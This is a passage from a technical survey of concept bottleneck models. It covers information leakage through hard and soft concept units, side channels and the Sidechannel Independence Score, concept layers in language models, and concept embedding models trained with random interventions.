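Parisini and colleagues hold that hard models, by construction, can't leak, while Mahinpei and colleagues warn that leakage may be a problem whatever the form of the concept values. They partly mean different things by leakage. In the experiment with random boundaries, the binary values seem to be the true labels of meaningless concepts. Those labels predict parity better than chance, but a unit that outputs them exactly carries no information beyond the labels, so this isn't leakage in the usual sense. The experiment still shows that a hard model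 can be accurate for reasons that its concept names don't explain.

Hard units can also leak in the strict sense, through their mistakes. In the earlier example, half of the knees have spurs, half are severe, and the two agree in 80% of knees. Suppose the encoder wrongly reports spurs in half of the severe knees that lack them and misses the spurs in half of the mild knees that have them. Its binary output is correct for 90% of knees and also matches severity in 90%, so it carries 0.53 bits about severity, compared with 0.28 for the true concept. This can happen even when the encoder is trained without a task loss, if spurs are hard to see and the encoder predicts them from a narrow joint space.

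A binary unit that makes no mistakes can't do this, so hard leakage, unlike soft leakage, always costs concept accuracy. The cost can be small when there are many concepts. If $e_j$ is the error rate of concept $j$, and $h(e_j)$ is the entropy of a coin that comes up heads with that probability, then

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) \le \sum_j h(e_j)$$

With 112 concepts and an error rate of 4%, the limit is 27 bits, while identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6 bits. Most mistakes are useless noise, so an independently trained encoder will fall far below this limit. But joint training rewards an encoder for making its mistakes informative. On CUB, the hard joint model in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* had an oracle impurity of 4.31, closer to the soft joint model's 4.69 than to the hard independent model's 3.77, though these differences are small relative to the noise in the score.

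Koh and colleagues describe joint training as letting the model refine its version of the concepts to improve its answers. With binary values, this means moving the cutoff between "present" and "absent". If large bone spurs predict severity better than spurs in general, the unit may learn to output 1 only for large ones. The output still looks like a yes or no, so a radiologist cannot tell that the concept's definition has changed.

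A binary unit can also respond to the wrong part of the image. Koh and colleagues caution that a model can reach high concept accuracy by using accidental cues if the validation images contain the same cues. Rounding the unit's output doesn't prevent this, because the cue still determines which side of the boundary an image falls on.

Measuring concept accuracy separately for each answer helps to detect both faults. In the knee example, the unit is right for every knee in which spurs and severity agree but for only half of those in which they disagree. The overall accuracy of 90% obscures this failure. The test needs images with the same answer but different values of the concept. CUB's cleaned labels give every image of a species the same concept values, so researchers using CUB have to use the workers' original labels or edit the images.

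## Adding a side channel for information the concepts lack

When concepts are missing, using binary concept values lowers accuracy. A developer can recover the lost accuracy by adding a side channel, which carries other information from the input to the label predictor, and the concept units can still keep their meaning. But part of each answer then comes from information no user can name, and ordinary training does nothing to keep that part small.

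### The main forms

The simplest form, usually called a hybrid or concept residual model, adds units that have no assigned concept. The label predictor receives both the concept values $\hat{c}$ and the values $z$ of these extra units, so $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}, z)$. The concept loss applies only to $\hat{c}$.

Another form adds two scores, $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c}) + s(x)$, which is how Debot and Marra describe the hybrid post-hoc model. An interpretable predictor $f$, such as a linear layer, computes one score from the concepts, and the side channel $s$ computes the other from the input. A user can at least see how much each contributes. If the concepts contribute 1.2 to a severity score of 2.1, the side channel contributes the other 0.9.

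Havasi and colleagues treat the unnamed information as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that has no labels and that the model has to infer. Their extra units are binary, and the model samples them along with the concepts. They also estimate how much of the useful information the named concepts supply, with a completeness score:

$$\tau = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

In the two-coin example, the first coin provides 0.31 of the 0.81 bits about the answer, so τ is 0.38.

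In some designs, the channel controls how the model uses the concepts. The Concept Memory Reasoner learns a set of logic rules, and its channel picks one for each input. The Deep Concept Reasoner's channel writes a new rule for each input. The user sees a readable rule applied to named concepts, but an opaque network chose it. Suppose all five concepts are present and the rule is "yes if all five are present". Debot and Marra point out that the user can't tell why the network didn't choose "yes if the first is present", or "always yes", which would make the concepts irrelevant.

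### How a second path changes the training pressure

In the earlier squared-error example, ten concepts with weights of 0.3 gave a grade that was 0.5 too high, and training at λ = 1 moved each concept value by 0.08 to compensate. If the model also has a channel score $s$ that can change without adding a penalty, the loss is lowest when $s$ = −0.5, which corrects the whole error and leaves the concepts at their true values.

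If a penalty $\mu s^2$ restrains the channel, the remaining error is

$$r = \frac{r_0}{1 + \sum_i w_i^2/\lambda + 1/\mu}$$

and concept *j* moves by $-r w_j/\lambda$. With μ = 0.1, each concept moves by 0.013. A stronger penalty on the channel therefore pushes the concepts further from their labels, unless the developer also stops the task loss from reaching the concept encoder.

The same freedom lets the label predictor ignore the concepts. For any concept weights $w$, the channel can learn $s(x) = y(x) - w \cdot \hat{c}(x)$, and the total is still right. Weights of 0.3, 0 and −0.3 therefore all give the same task loss. But with a weight of 0, correcting a concept has no effect, and with −0.3, marking a missed bone spur as present lowers the predicted severity.

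*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* gives some evidence on whether a side channel helps the concepts in practice, by comparing ordinary joint models with and without one. It uses Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and the first version lacks concepts that separate some of the classes.

| Dataset | Task accuracy, without → with channel | Concept accuracy, without → with channel |
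|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, incomplete | 91.19 → 91.02 | 96.74 → 96.13 |
| Fashion-MNIST, complete | 92.00 → 92.18 | 97.33 → 97.38 |
| CUB | 73.76 → 74.36 | 80.90 → 82.79 |
| CelebA | 79.28 → 79.55 | 79.77 → 79.97 |

The paper describes the gains as consistent and attributes the better concept accuracy to easier optimisation. But task and concept accuracy both fell slightly on the incomplete concept set, where the concept units are under the most pressure to carry extra task information and a side channel should therefore help most. A linear predictor gets only 60% from the true concepts there, so the ordinary model must have reached 91% through leakage. If its concept units can carry the missing information with little increase in concept loss, moving that information into a new channel would do little to reduce the training loss. The gain on CUB is larger, although concept accuracy with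 and without the side channel is far below the 95% or more that other papers report on that dataset.

Adding a side channel to a joint model therefore does not reliably prevent leakage. It works better when combined with a method that keeps the missing information out of the concept units.

### Measuring reliance on the channel

Debot and Marra describe all these designs with one formula:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\, p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid c, z)$$

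They call this the default mode. In bottleneck mode, they replace $p(z \mid x)$ with a distribution $p(z)$ that doesn't depend on the input, so only the concepts can make one input's answer differ from another's. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same answer:

$$\mathrm{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}[y_x = \bar{y}_x]\big]$$

Here $y_x$ is the default answer and $\bar{y}_x$ is the bottleneck answer. A score of 1 means switching off the channel never changes the answer.

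In the earlier knee example, half the knees have spurs, half are severe, and 80% have both or neither. Suppose two models detect spurs perfectly and answer "severe" when their score is above 0. Model A's score is $c - 0.5 + z$, where $z$ is 0 when spurs and severity agree, 1 for severe knees without spurs, and −1 for mild knees with them. Model B ignores the concept and uses only $z$ as its score, with $z$ equal to 1 for severe knees and −1 for mild ones. In both models $z$ averages 0, and bottleneck mode replaces $z$ with that average for every knee.

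| Model | Accuracy, default mode | Accuracy, bottleneck mode | SIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| B | 100% | 50% | 50% |

SIS can distinguish these models, but concept accuracy and task accuracy can't. Both label predictors are also easy to read, since each is a short sum. Debot and Marra call this functional interpretability and distinguish it from representation interpretability, which requires the inputs to the sum to be interpretable as well. Model B is functionally interpretable but has no representation interpretability.

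They also explain why the completeness score can't replace SIS. Suppose the concepts determine the answer, but the label predictor gives them weights of zero and gets the answer from the side channel. The completeness score is then 1 because the channel contains nothing the concepts lack, but SIS is low because switching off the channel changes the answer.

The score needs a baseline, though. Model B scores 50% without using its concept, because a constant answer is right for half of the knees. If only 10% of knees were severe, its bottleneck mode would always answer "mild" and SIS would be 90%. It's therefore worth reporting the accuracy of bottleneck mode and how often the default answers agree with the best constant answer.

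Accuracy also limits the score. If the default mode is right more often than the bottleneck mode, the two must disagree at least that often:

$$\mathrm{SIS} \le 1 - (A_{default} - A_{bottleneck})$$

Model A reaches this limit. Its channel changes the answer only for the 20% of knees where the concept alone would give the wrong answer, so any model that gives the correct answer for every knee must rely on its channel at least as much.

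#### How many test examples the score needs

Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. For a test set of $n$ independent examples,

$$P\big(|\widehat{\mathrm{SIS}} - \mathrm{SIS}| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

They say that a measured score of 60% on 1,000 examples gives a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 62%. That is too narrow. Setting the right side to 0.05 gives

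$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.043$$

so the interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%. An error of 2 points at 95% confidence would take about 4,600 examples. With 1,000, the inequality guarantees an error below 2 points with a confidence of only about 10%. (The usual normal approximation gives about ±3 points, which is still wider than the paper's interval.)

The choice of $p(z)$ also affects the result. Debot and Marra use one average vector because the more natural choice, averaging over the channel values of all training images, is too slow for long vectors. Few real images may produce a similar vector, and the label predictor may give odd outputs for it. When Debot and Marra train with their penalty, they learn the substitute vector along with the rest of the model. Part of the difference between penalised and unpenalised models could therefore come from a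 better substitute rather than from less reliance on the channel.

### Penalising disagreement between the two modes

The penalty adds the gap between the modes to the training loss. For each example, training minimises

$$-\log p(y \mid c, x) - \alpha \log p(c \mid x) + \beta\, \mathrm{DIV}\big(p(y \mid c, x)\,\|\,p(\bar{y} \mid c, x)\big)$$

where DIV measures how different the two sets of answer probabilities are, α weights the concept loss, and β sets the price of relying on the channel. One option for DIV is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no answer is simply the difference between the two probabilities. Suppose a knee is severe, and the model gives "severe" a probability of 0.95 with the channel and 0.60 without it. Using the channel lowers the task loss by 0.46 and costs 0.35β. If the concept-only answer stays the same, the channel is worth using for this knee only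 when β is below about 1.3.

Training can also reduce the penalty by improving the concept-only answer. This is desirable if the label predictor learns to use the concepts well, but in a joint model with soft values, the improvement could also come from leakage. The concept units would then carry the side channel's information, and SIS would rise without the answers becoming easier to explain. Debot and Marra guard against this by rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 and blocking the task gradient from passing back through them. A developer who adds their penalty to an ordinary joint model should also measure leakage.

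#### CelebA and MNIST-Addition

Debot and Marra tested five designs on two datasets. On CelebA, the task was to predict whether a face is male, young and attractive from the dataset's other attributes, which aren't enough to determine the answers. On MNIST-Addition, the concepts are complete, but a linear layer can't combine them. They tried penalty weights from 0 to 5 and plotted accuracy against SIS.

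Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS, even on MNIST-Addition with neural-network label predictors, which had all the concepts they needed and the capacity to combine them. These predictors still used the side channel, as one would expect if the task loss is the same whichever route produces the answer. With the penalty, they hardly used it and were still accurate, while linear predictors traded accuracy for independence from the channel.

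On CelebA, models with a higher SIS were generally less accurate, but the difference could be small. Debot and Marra compared the most accurate linear models trained with and without the penalty. Going by the order in which they list the figures, accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without. For the answer "young", many of the largest weights in the unpenalised model belonged to unnamed channel units. In the penalised model, the largest weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair, and concepts had a much larger share of the total weight.

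Weights alone would be weak evidence, because a network can halve a weight and double the unit's output without changing any answer. SIS compares answers, so rescaling doesn't affect it. The penalised models also improved more when users corrected concepts, which supports the same conclusion. The loss of accuracy is still likely to be larger when the named concepts determine less of the answer.

### Other ways to control the channel

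#### Removing concept information from the channel

Decorrelation methods penalise statistical dependence between the channel and the concepts, which helps with interventions. If the channel also encodes "bone spurs", it stays unchanged when a user corrects that concept, and the label predictor may still use the uncorrected information.

But a channel can be independent of the concepts and still determine many answers. With the two coins, a channel that reports only the second coin has no information about the first. The answer "at least one coin shows heads" still depends on the channel whenever the first coin is tails, and fixing the channel at either value changes a quarter of the answers. Decorrelation can't reduce this reliance, because the penalty allows any channel that is independent of the concepts.

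Removing concept information from the side channel can also lower accuracy for no benefit. When the concepts are complete, a channel without concept information has nothing useful to carry. Debot and Marra give the example of the Concept Memory Reasoner, whose channel needs concept information to pick the right rule and would otherwise choose effectively at random. They add that a channel does no harm, whatever it contains, if the label predictor doesn't use it.

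#### Switching the channel off during training

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* introduces a design called CREAM, which randomly drops the whole channel during training with probability *p*. On average, training then minimises

$$(1-p)\,L_Y(f(\hat{c}, z), y) + p\,L_Y(f(\hat{c}, 0), y)$$

The second term trains the label predictor to predict from the concepts alone, but neither term penalises disagreement between its predictions with the channel on and off. A flexible predictor can therefore learn to make the best concept-only prediction when the channel is off and use the channel fully when it is on. Model A from the knee example does this, and no dropout rate below 1 would push its SIS above 80%. This fits Debot and Marra's results on CelebA, where dropout raised SIS only as far as it could without reducing accuracy. Their own penalty can raise SIS further because it lets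 the developer trade accuracy for independence.

CREAM also restricts which concepts can affect which answers. Experts draw a graph, and the network has no connections outside it. In Fashion-MNIST, the concept "tops" connects to T-shirts, pullovers and shirts but not to boots. These restrictions make leakage harder. On the incomplete concept set and without a channel, models with the concept-to-answer restrictions reached about 57% accuracy, just under the 60% that the true concepts support. A model with only the graph's links between concepts reached 90%. The paper concludes that the restrictions prevent leakage entirely, but it defines leakage as accuracy above the 60% reference, so it could miss a small amount of leakage in models that score below 60%.

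Adding the channel then raised CREAM's accuracy from 57.1% to 92.4%, close to the unrestricted network's 92.7%. The channel varied most for classes that the concepts can't separate, such as T-shirts and shirts, and hardly varied for trousers and dresses, which the concepts identify. A side channel should work this way, but the model still relies on it heavily. If the concepts support at most 60% accuracy, the channel must change at least 32% of the answers to reach 92.4%, so SIS can't exceed about 68%.

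The paper measures reliance differently, with a score called Concept Channel Importance (CCI):

$$\mathrm{CCI} = \frac{\phi_c}{\phi_c + \phi_z}$$

Here $\phi_c$ and $\phi_z$ are the contributions of the concepts and the channel to predictive performance. Each is a Shapley value, the average of what a part adds on its own and what it adds when the other part is already present. Suppose the concepts alone reduce the loss by 0.6, the channel alone by 0.5, and both together by 0.8. The concepts contribute (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45 and the channel (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35, so CCI is 0.56.

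The paper recommends keeping CCI above 0.5, and this example meets that threshold. But CCI divides credit for performance over the whole dataset, while SIS counts the answers that would change. When both paths carry the same information, CCI splits the credit between them even if the label predictor doesn't need the channel. A CCI above 0.5 also doesn't mean that the concepts determine any particular answer, so it would be a poor threshold for a doctor who needs to know whether the named signs explain this patient's grade.

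Higher dropout rates raised CCI, as intended, and models with higher CCI gained more accuracy from interventions. The paper also removed groups of CUB concepts and found that accuracy hardly changed until more than 55% of them were gone, so stable accuracy doesn't rule out a growing reliance on the side channel. At a dropout rate of *p* = 0.1, CCI fell below the threshold once about 40% of the concepts were missing, but at *p* = 0.8 it stayed above the threshold with only about 10% of the concepts left. The paper suggests starting at 0.8 and using less dropout when the concept set is nearly complete.

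#### Training the concepts first

Incremental residual models predict as much of the answer as possible from the concepts and use the channel for the rest. Debot and Marra tested a version inspired by a 2024 design of Shang and colleagues. It adds a score from the concepts to a score from the channel, $f(\hat{c}) + g(z)$. One loss trains $f$ to predict the answer from the concepts alone, and another trains the channel's score.

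This rules out the arbitrary concept weights described earlier, because $f$ must now work without help. It puts no limit on $g$, which can still overturn the concept score for any input. SIS on CelebA improved only slightly. The method also requires a label predictor that splits into two separate sums, so it can't be added to every design. (Debot and Marra tested an adaptation, so the original method might do better.)

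### Language models with a concept layer

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and no practical list of concepts covers everything that prediction depends on. Developers who add a concept layer to such a model therefore almost have to add a side channel for information outside the named concepts.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) builds a concept bottleneck model from Llama 3 8B, an existing open model. Llama's internal state feeds a concept layer and a parallel unnamed layer, and a linear layer turns both outputs into scores for the next token. The concepts are the categories of each dataset, such as the four topics of a news collection. Four topics can't determine the next word, so the unnamed layer has to supply most of the information needed to predict it.

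The risk is that it also carries the topic, which would make the concept units irrelevant. Sun and colleagues use adversarial training to prevent this:

1. A small linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the unnamed layer's output.
2. The unnamed layer learns to make the classifier's predictions uniform, so that every concept looks equally likely.
3. Both train at the same time as the rest of the model, which learns the concepts and the next token. The classifier is discarded afterwards.

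To test the result, they set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated text without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text matched the chosen category. The last column shows what the average score would be if the concept units had no effect.

| Dataset | With adversarial training | Without | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
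| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| AG News (4 topics) | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| DBpedia (14 categories) | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Without adversarial training, the scores are low, but on news and DBpedia they are at least twice chance level, so the concept units had some influence even then. Sun and colleagues describe these scores as close to random. Adversarial training made the influence much stronger. Concept detection was almost equally accurate with and without it, at 94% to 99%, so a unit can detect its concept well and still have little effect on the text.

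This is a form of decorrelation and has the same limits. It removes only what a linear classifier can find, so the unnamed layer may still encode the topic nonlinearly. The steering scores show that a strong push on a concept unit changes the text, but not that the units explain ordinary text. Measuring that would require something like SIS, holding the unnamed layer fixed and comparing the next-token predictions.

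Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, trained a much larger concept layer from the start. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* describes a model with about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that it learns without labels, and a residual. The model splits its internal state $h$ into

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

where $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is the same for the discovered ones, and ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so each token's score is the exact sum of three contributions.

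Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains the training. Besides the loss for predicting hidden tokens, there are three others:

- **Concept loss.** The labels apply to a passage, not to single tokens, so the model combines its token-level probabilities into the chance that the concept appears at least once. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.71.
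- **Reconstruction loss.** The discovered concepts learn to match what is left of $h$ after subtracting the true named concepts.
- **Independence loss.** This penalises covariance between the named and discovered parts, and changes only the discovered part.

Training also drops the residual at random, as CREAM does with its side channel. To limit leakage, training replaces the predicted named concepts with the true ones, always at the start and less often later.

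Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the concept layer as cutting the direct path from the internal state to the output, but the residual ε reopens that path. Because ε is defined as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, the three parts always add up to the original state $h$ when the model keeps the residual. This holds even if the named concepts explain almost nothing, so an exact sum is not evidence of a bottleneck.

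Guide Labs measures how much the concepts contribute by adding the absolute contributions of the named and discovered concepts and dividing by the total for all three parts, including the residual. It reports that this share rises as models get larger and train for longer. But the discovered concepts have no labels in training, so by the standard of this field they belong to the side channel. If the named concepts contributed 1 unit, the discovered ones 8 and the residual 1, the measure would be 90%, although the named concepts supplied only 10%. To show how far the model depends on concepts with known meanings, the named share has to be reported separately, preferably with the share of token predictions that stay the same when the other two parts are fixed.

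## Using concept embeddings and training with random interventions

A concept embedding represents each concept as a vector with spare entries that can hold whatever else the answer depends on, so unnamed information passes through the concept units instead of around them, as it does in a side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known design of this kind, the concept embedding model (CEM), in *Concept Embedding Models*. They wanted a model that stays accurate when the concept list is incomplete and still responds to corrections. The hybrid models in their experiments hardly responded to corrections.

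### Two vectors and a score

A CEM computes its answer in five steps:

1. An image network turns the input into a list of features, $h$.
2. For each concept *i*, two small layers turn $h$ into two vectors with $m$ entries each. $v_i^+$ stands for the concept being present and $v_i^-$ for its being absent.
3. A scoring function reads both vectors and outputs the probability that the concept is present, $p_i = \sigma(w^+ \cdot v_i^+ + w^- \cdot v_i^- + b)$. All concepts share the same scoring weights.
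4. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to the score: $v_i = p_i v_i^+ + (1-p_i)\,v_i^-$.
5. The label predictor, usually a linear layer, receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts.

With 112 bird concepts and 16 entries per vector, the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers, while the user sees 112 probabilities. To correct a concept, the user sets its probability to 1 or 0. If the model gives bone spurs a probability of 0.1 and a radiologist marks them as present, the label predictor receives $v^+$ alone instead of a mixture that is 90% $v^-$.

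Both vectors come from the image, so two knees with spurs have different $v^+$ vectors. A correction in a CEM therefore keeps the other information in the vectors, whereas the same correction in an ordinary bottleneck model would set the concept to 1 for both knees.

Training is joint, and the concept loss compares the scores $p_i$ with the concept labels.

### Which gradients reach the vectors

Let $u$ be the gradient of the task loss with respect to one mixed vector. Leaving out the index, the chain rule gives

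$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v^+} = p\,u + \big[\,p(1-p)\,u \cdot (v^+ - v^-) + \lambda\,(p - c)\,\big]\,w^+$$

The first term is the direct path of the task loss, which can push $v^+$ in any direction. The bracket contains everything that passes through the score, including the whole effect of the concept loss. It multiplies $w^+$, so the concept loss can move $v^+$ only along the direction of $w^+$. (For $v^-$, the first factor is $1-p$ and the last is $w^-$.) With 16 entries per vector, a pair has 32 numbers. At any moment in training, the concept loss acts on one weighted sum of them, and only the task loss acts in the other 31 directions.

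The task loss also affects the score, through $u \cdot (v^+ - v^-)$. An ordinary soft model can pass extra information to the label predictor only by shifting its probabilities. A CEM can pass much more through its vectors, so its probabilities can stay close to their labels.

The two-coin example shows what this allows. The named concept is again "the first coin shows heads", and the answer is "at least one coin shows heads". Suppose each vector has three entries. The first is 1 in $v^+$ and 0 in $v^-$, and the other two are the same in both vectors. The second is 1 if the second coin shows heads and 0 otherwise. The third is 5 if the first coin shows heads and −5 if it shows tails. The score is the sigmoid of the third entry, which is 0.993 for heads and 0.007 for tails, so the concept loss is almost zero. The label predictor outputs "yes" when the first two entries of the mixed vector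 add up to more than 0.5, and it is always right.

Now a user corrects the concept on every toss. The first entry becomes 1 or 0, the second stays the same, and accuracy remains 100%, although the true concept alone allows only 75%. The intervention score is 0.75 − 1.00 = −0.25. By this measure, the model does better than one with no leakage.

### Random replacement of scores by true values

Joint training alone rarely exposes a CEM to corrected scores. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore added RandInt, short for random interventions. For each concept in each training example, RandInt has a probability $p_{int}$ of replacing the score with the true value. They set $p_{int}$ to 0.25. At test time the model uses its own scores unless someone corrects them.

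When RandInt replaces the score of a present concept, the mixed vector is $v^+$, so the direct task gradient reaches only $v^+$. No task gradient passes through the score, because it no longer affects the answer. The concept loss still updates both vectors. The table shows how the direct task gradient divides between $v^+$ and $v^-$ when the concept is present, if $u$ is the same in every case.

| Predicted score | Without replacement | With replacement | Average at $p_{int}$ = 0.25 |
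|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 1 / 0 | 0.925 / 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 1 / 0 | 0.325 / 0.675 |

RandInt changes little when the model already detects the concept. It matters most when the model misses it, because $v^+$ would otherwise get almost no training on images where a user would later need it.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that raising $p_{int}$ slightly lowered accuracy without corrections and made corrections much more effective, with little further gain beyond about 0.25. The method doesn't transfer well to ordinary bottleneck models. On an incomplete concept set it made corrections less effective, and on a complete one it helped slightly. Their explanation is that a single number has no spare capacity, so random replacement works like dropout and teaches the label predictor to depend less on each concept. (As $p_{int}$ approaches 1, it turns into something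 close to independent training.)

A 2023 successor, the intervention-aware CEM, adds a loss term for performance under corrections instead of relying on random replacement alone.

### The results of 2022

The original experiments used three small synthetic tasks and two sets of photographs. In XOR, the answer is the exclusive-or of the two concepts. In Trigonometry, the concepts are the signs of three hidden numbers, and the answer is whether the first two numbers have a positive sum. In Dot, each concept is which side of a fixed line one of two hidden arrows is on, and the answer is whether the arrows point in roughly the same direction. The CelebA task has 256 classes formed from eight attributes of a face, but the model gets only six of those attributes as concepts. All the label predictors were linear. The table gives task accuracy in per cent.

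| Task | No concepts | Hard | Soft | Hybrid | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometry | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

The CEM matches or beats the network without concepts on nearly every task, and all the concept-based models have similar average concept accuracy. At the time, this seemed to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and the paper presents it that way.

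Two of the synthetic results are also strong evidence of leakage. A linear predictor can't solve exclusive-or if each vector depends only on its own concept. The CEM reached 99.2%, so at least one vector must carry information about the other concept or the answer. In Dot, two arrows point in roughly the same direction 75% of the time when they are on the same side of the line, and 25% of the time when they are on opposite sides. A label predictor given only the true concepts therefore can't exceed 75% accuracy, but the CEM reached 97.1%.

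On both sets of photographs, the CEM's accuracy also rose clearly as users corrected randomly chosen concepts, while the hybrid model's hardly moved. Independently trained soft models responded better than the CEM to correct interventions on CUB, where the concepts are complete, but the CEM did far better on CelebA. It tolerated a few wrong corrections better than the ordinary models did. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the wrong vector contains useful information about the answer. This tolerance helps users who make mistakes, but it also means that some answers hardly depend on the concept the user has just changed.

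#### A score that rewards class information

The paper introduced the concept alignment score (CAS) to measure how well a vector represents its concept. CAS groups the test images by one concept's vectors into progressively more clusters and checks whether the images in each cluster share the same label for that concept. The CEM scored 86.1% on CUB and 79.5% on CelebA, compared with 80.8% and 75.6% for the soft model.

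A vector that encodes the bird's species would also score highly on CUB, because every image of a species has the same concept labels. The results are consistent with this. The network trained without concepts scored 82.1% on CUB, higher than the soft model, and the paper suggests that clusters of similar species explain this. On CelebA, where the concepts are balanced across classes by design, the same kind of network scored lowest, at 71.7%.

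Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found this kind of structure directly in the vectors. For the concept "has white wings", the vectors for birds with white wings formed one cluster and those for other birds formed another, and within each cluster birds of the same kind lay close together. When a CEM was trained on 28 of the concepts, a linear classifier could predict the other 84 from its vectors with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for a hybrid model. The researchers took both findings as signs of richer and more interpretable concepts, but under current definitions of leakage they are also signs of leakage.

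### Leakage in the vectors at every setting

Parisini and colleagues make a general version of that argument. The label predictor takes the mixed vectors as input, but training supervises only the scores. Nothing limits what else the vectors contain, so Parisini and colleagues expected heavy leakage at any setting. They trained CEMs with 16-entry vectors on TabularToy, dSprites and 3dshapes, over a range of concept weights and replacement probabilities.

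They first plotted the mixed vectors for one concept in two dimensions. A faithful representation of a yes-or-no concept would give two clusters with no further structure. In every model, they found further structure that followed the answer, and the vectors also clustered by the values of the other concepts.

CTL and ICL don't suit vectors, so they used three averages instead:

$$\tilde{I}^{CT} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \frac{I(v_i; y)}{H(y)}, \qquad \tilde{I}^{self} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \frac{I(v_i; c_i)}{H(c_i)}$$

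$$\tilde{I}^{IC} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j<i} \frac{I(v_i; c_j)}{H(c_j)}$$

The first measures how much a vector reveals about the answer, the second how much about its own concept, and the third how much about the other concepts. Across models, the first rose and fell with task accuracy, while concept accuracy tracked neither the first measure nor task accuracy. Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEMs owe much of their accuracy to leakage.

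The other two averages gave the more surprising result. Raising the concept weight or the replacement probability made each vector more informative about its own concept, as intended, but also about the other concepts. In ordinary bottleneck models, a higher concept weight reduces leakage. Parisini and colleagues also measured CTL and ICL on the scores $p_i$, and found that both fell with stronger supervision, as in an ordinary model. They interpret this as the extra information moving from the scores into the vectors. This fits the gradients, since the concept loss acts strongly on the score and on almost nothing else.

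The most convincing of these measurements is how much a concept's vector reveals about the other concepts. Parisini and colleagues chose datasets whose true concepts are independent or nearly so, which means a vector that carries only its own concept should reveal almost nothing about the others. The measurement of how much a vector reveals about the answer has no such baseline, because even a vector that carries only its own concept reveals something about the answer. That conclusion therefore depends on the plots and the link with task accuracy. All three datasets are synthetic, but the 2022 results on CUB are consistent with the argument. The CEM's accuracy was only mildly affected when training used a small fraction of the concepts, and Parisini and colleagues point out that this would be hard to explain if the answers depended mainly on the named concepts.

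#### Why a good intervention curve isn't enough

Correcting a concept in a CEM only selects one of two vectors, and both can contain the answer. Parisini and colleagues found CEMs with severe leakage and an intervention score of 0, as expected from the coin example. They conclude that neither concept accuracy nor intervention performance measures interpretability in these models.

They also describe how RandInt could improve the curve for the wrong reason. After a replacement, the label predictor always receives the vector that matches the true concept value. Training can therefore lower the loss by putting more information about the answer into the matching vector than into the other one. A user who corrects a concept then selects the vector with more of this information, and accuracy rises even if the concept itself is irrelevant. They call this alignment leakage. It was clearly present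 on TabularToy, where it grew with the concept weight and the replacement probability, but absent on dSprites and 3dshapes, so RandInt does not always cause it.

A linear label predictor is less useful for interpretation here than in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. Its weights can show that the seventh entry of the "bone spurs" vector matters more than the third entry of another concept's vector, but neither entry has a meaning of its own.

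### The case for benign leakage

In a single-author 2026 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that these models leak but disputes that leakage makes them worse. The argument is that if accuracy requires some leakage when concepts are missing, the aim should be to control where the extra information goes.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part $\bar{C}_i$, which a correction changes, and a remainder $R_i$, and if two conditions hold. Sufficiency requires the remainders together to supply what the concepts lack:

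$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

Localization requires the concept's own contribution to the answer to lie in the part that a correction changes:

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

Here $-i$ means all the concepts except *i*. With the two coins there is only one concept, and the first condition requires 0.50 bits and the second 0.31 bits. The table shows three possible remainders.

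| Remainder $R$ | $I(Y; R \mid C)$ | $I(Y; \bar{C} \mid R)$ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.31 |
| the second coin | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| the answer itself | 0.50 | 0 |

The second coin is surely the ideal remainder, yet it fails the second requirement because the first coin is more informative about the answer once the second coin is known, so the formula is best read loosely. *Position* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026), a set of conference slides on the same argument, words the condition in a way that fits the example better. Under this wording, the part that a correction changes must contain all the information about a concept that helps to predict the answer. A remainder that contains the whole answer fails on either reading because it makes the concept redundant.

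#### The loss with every concept corrected

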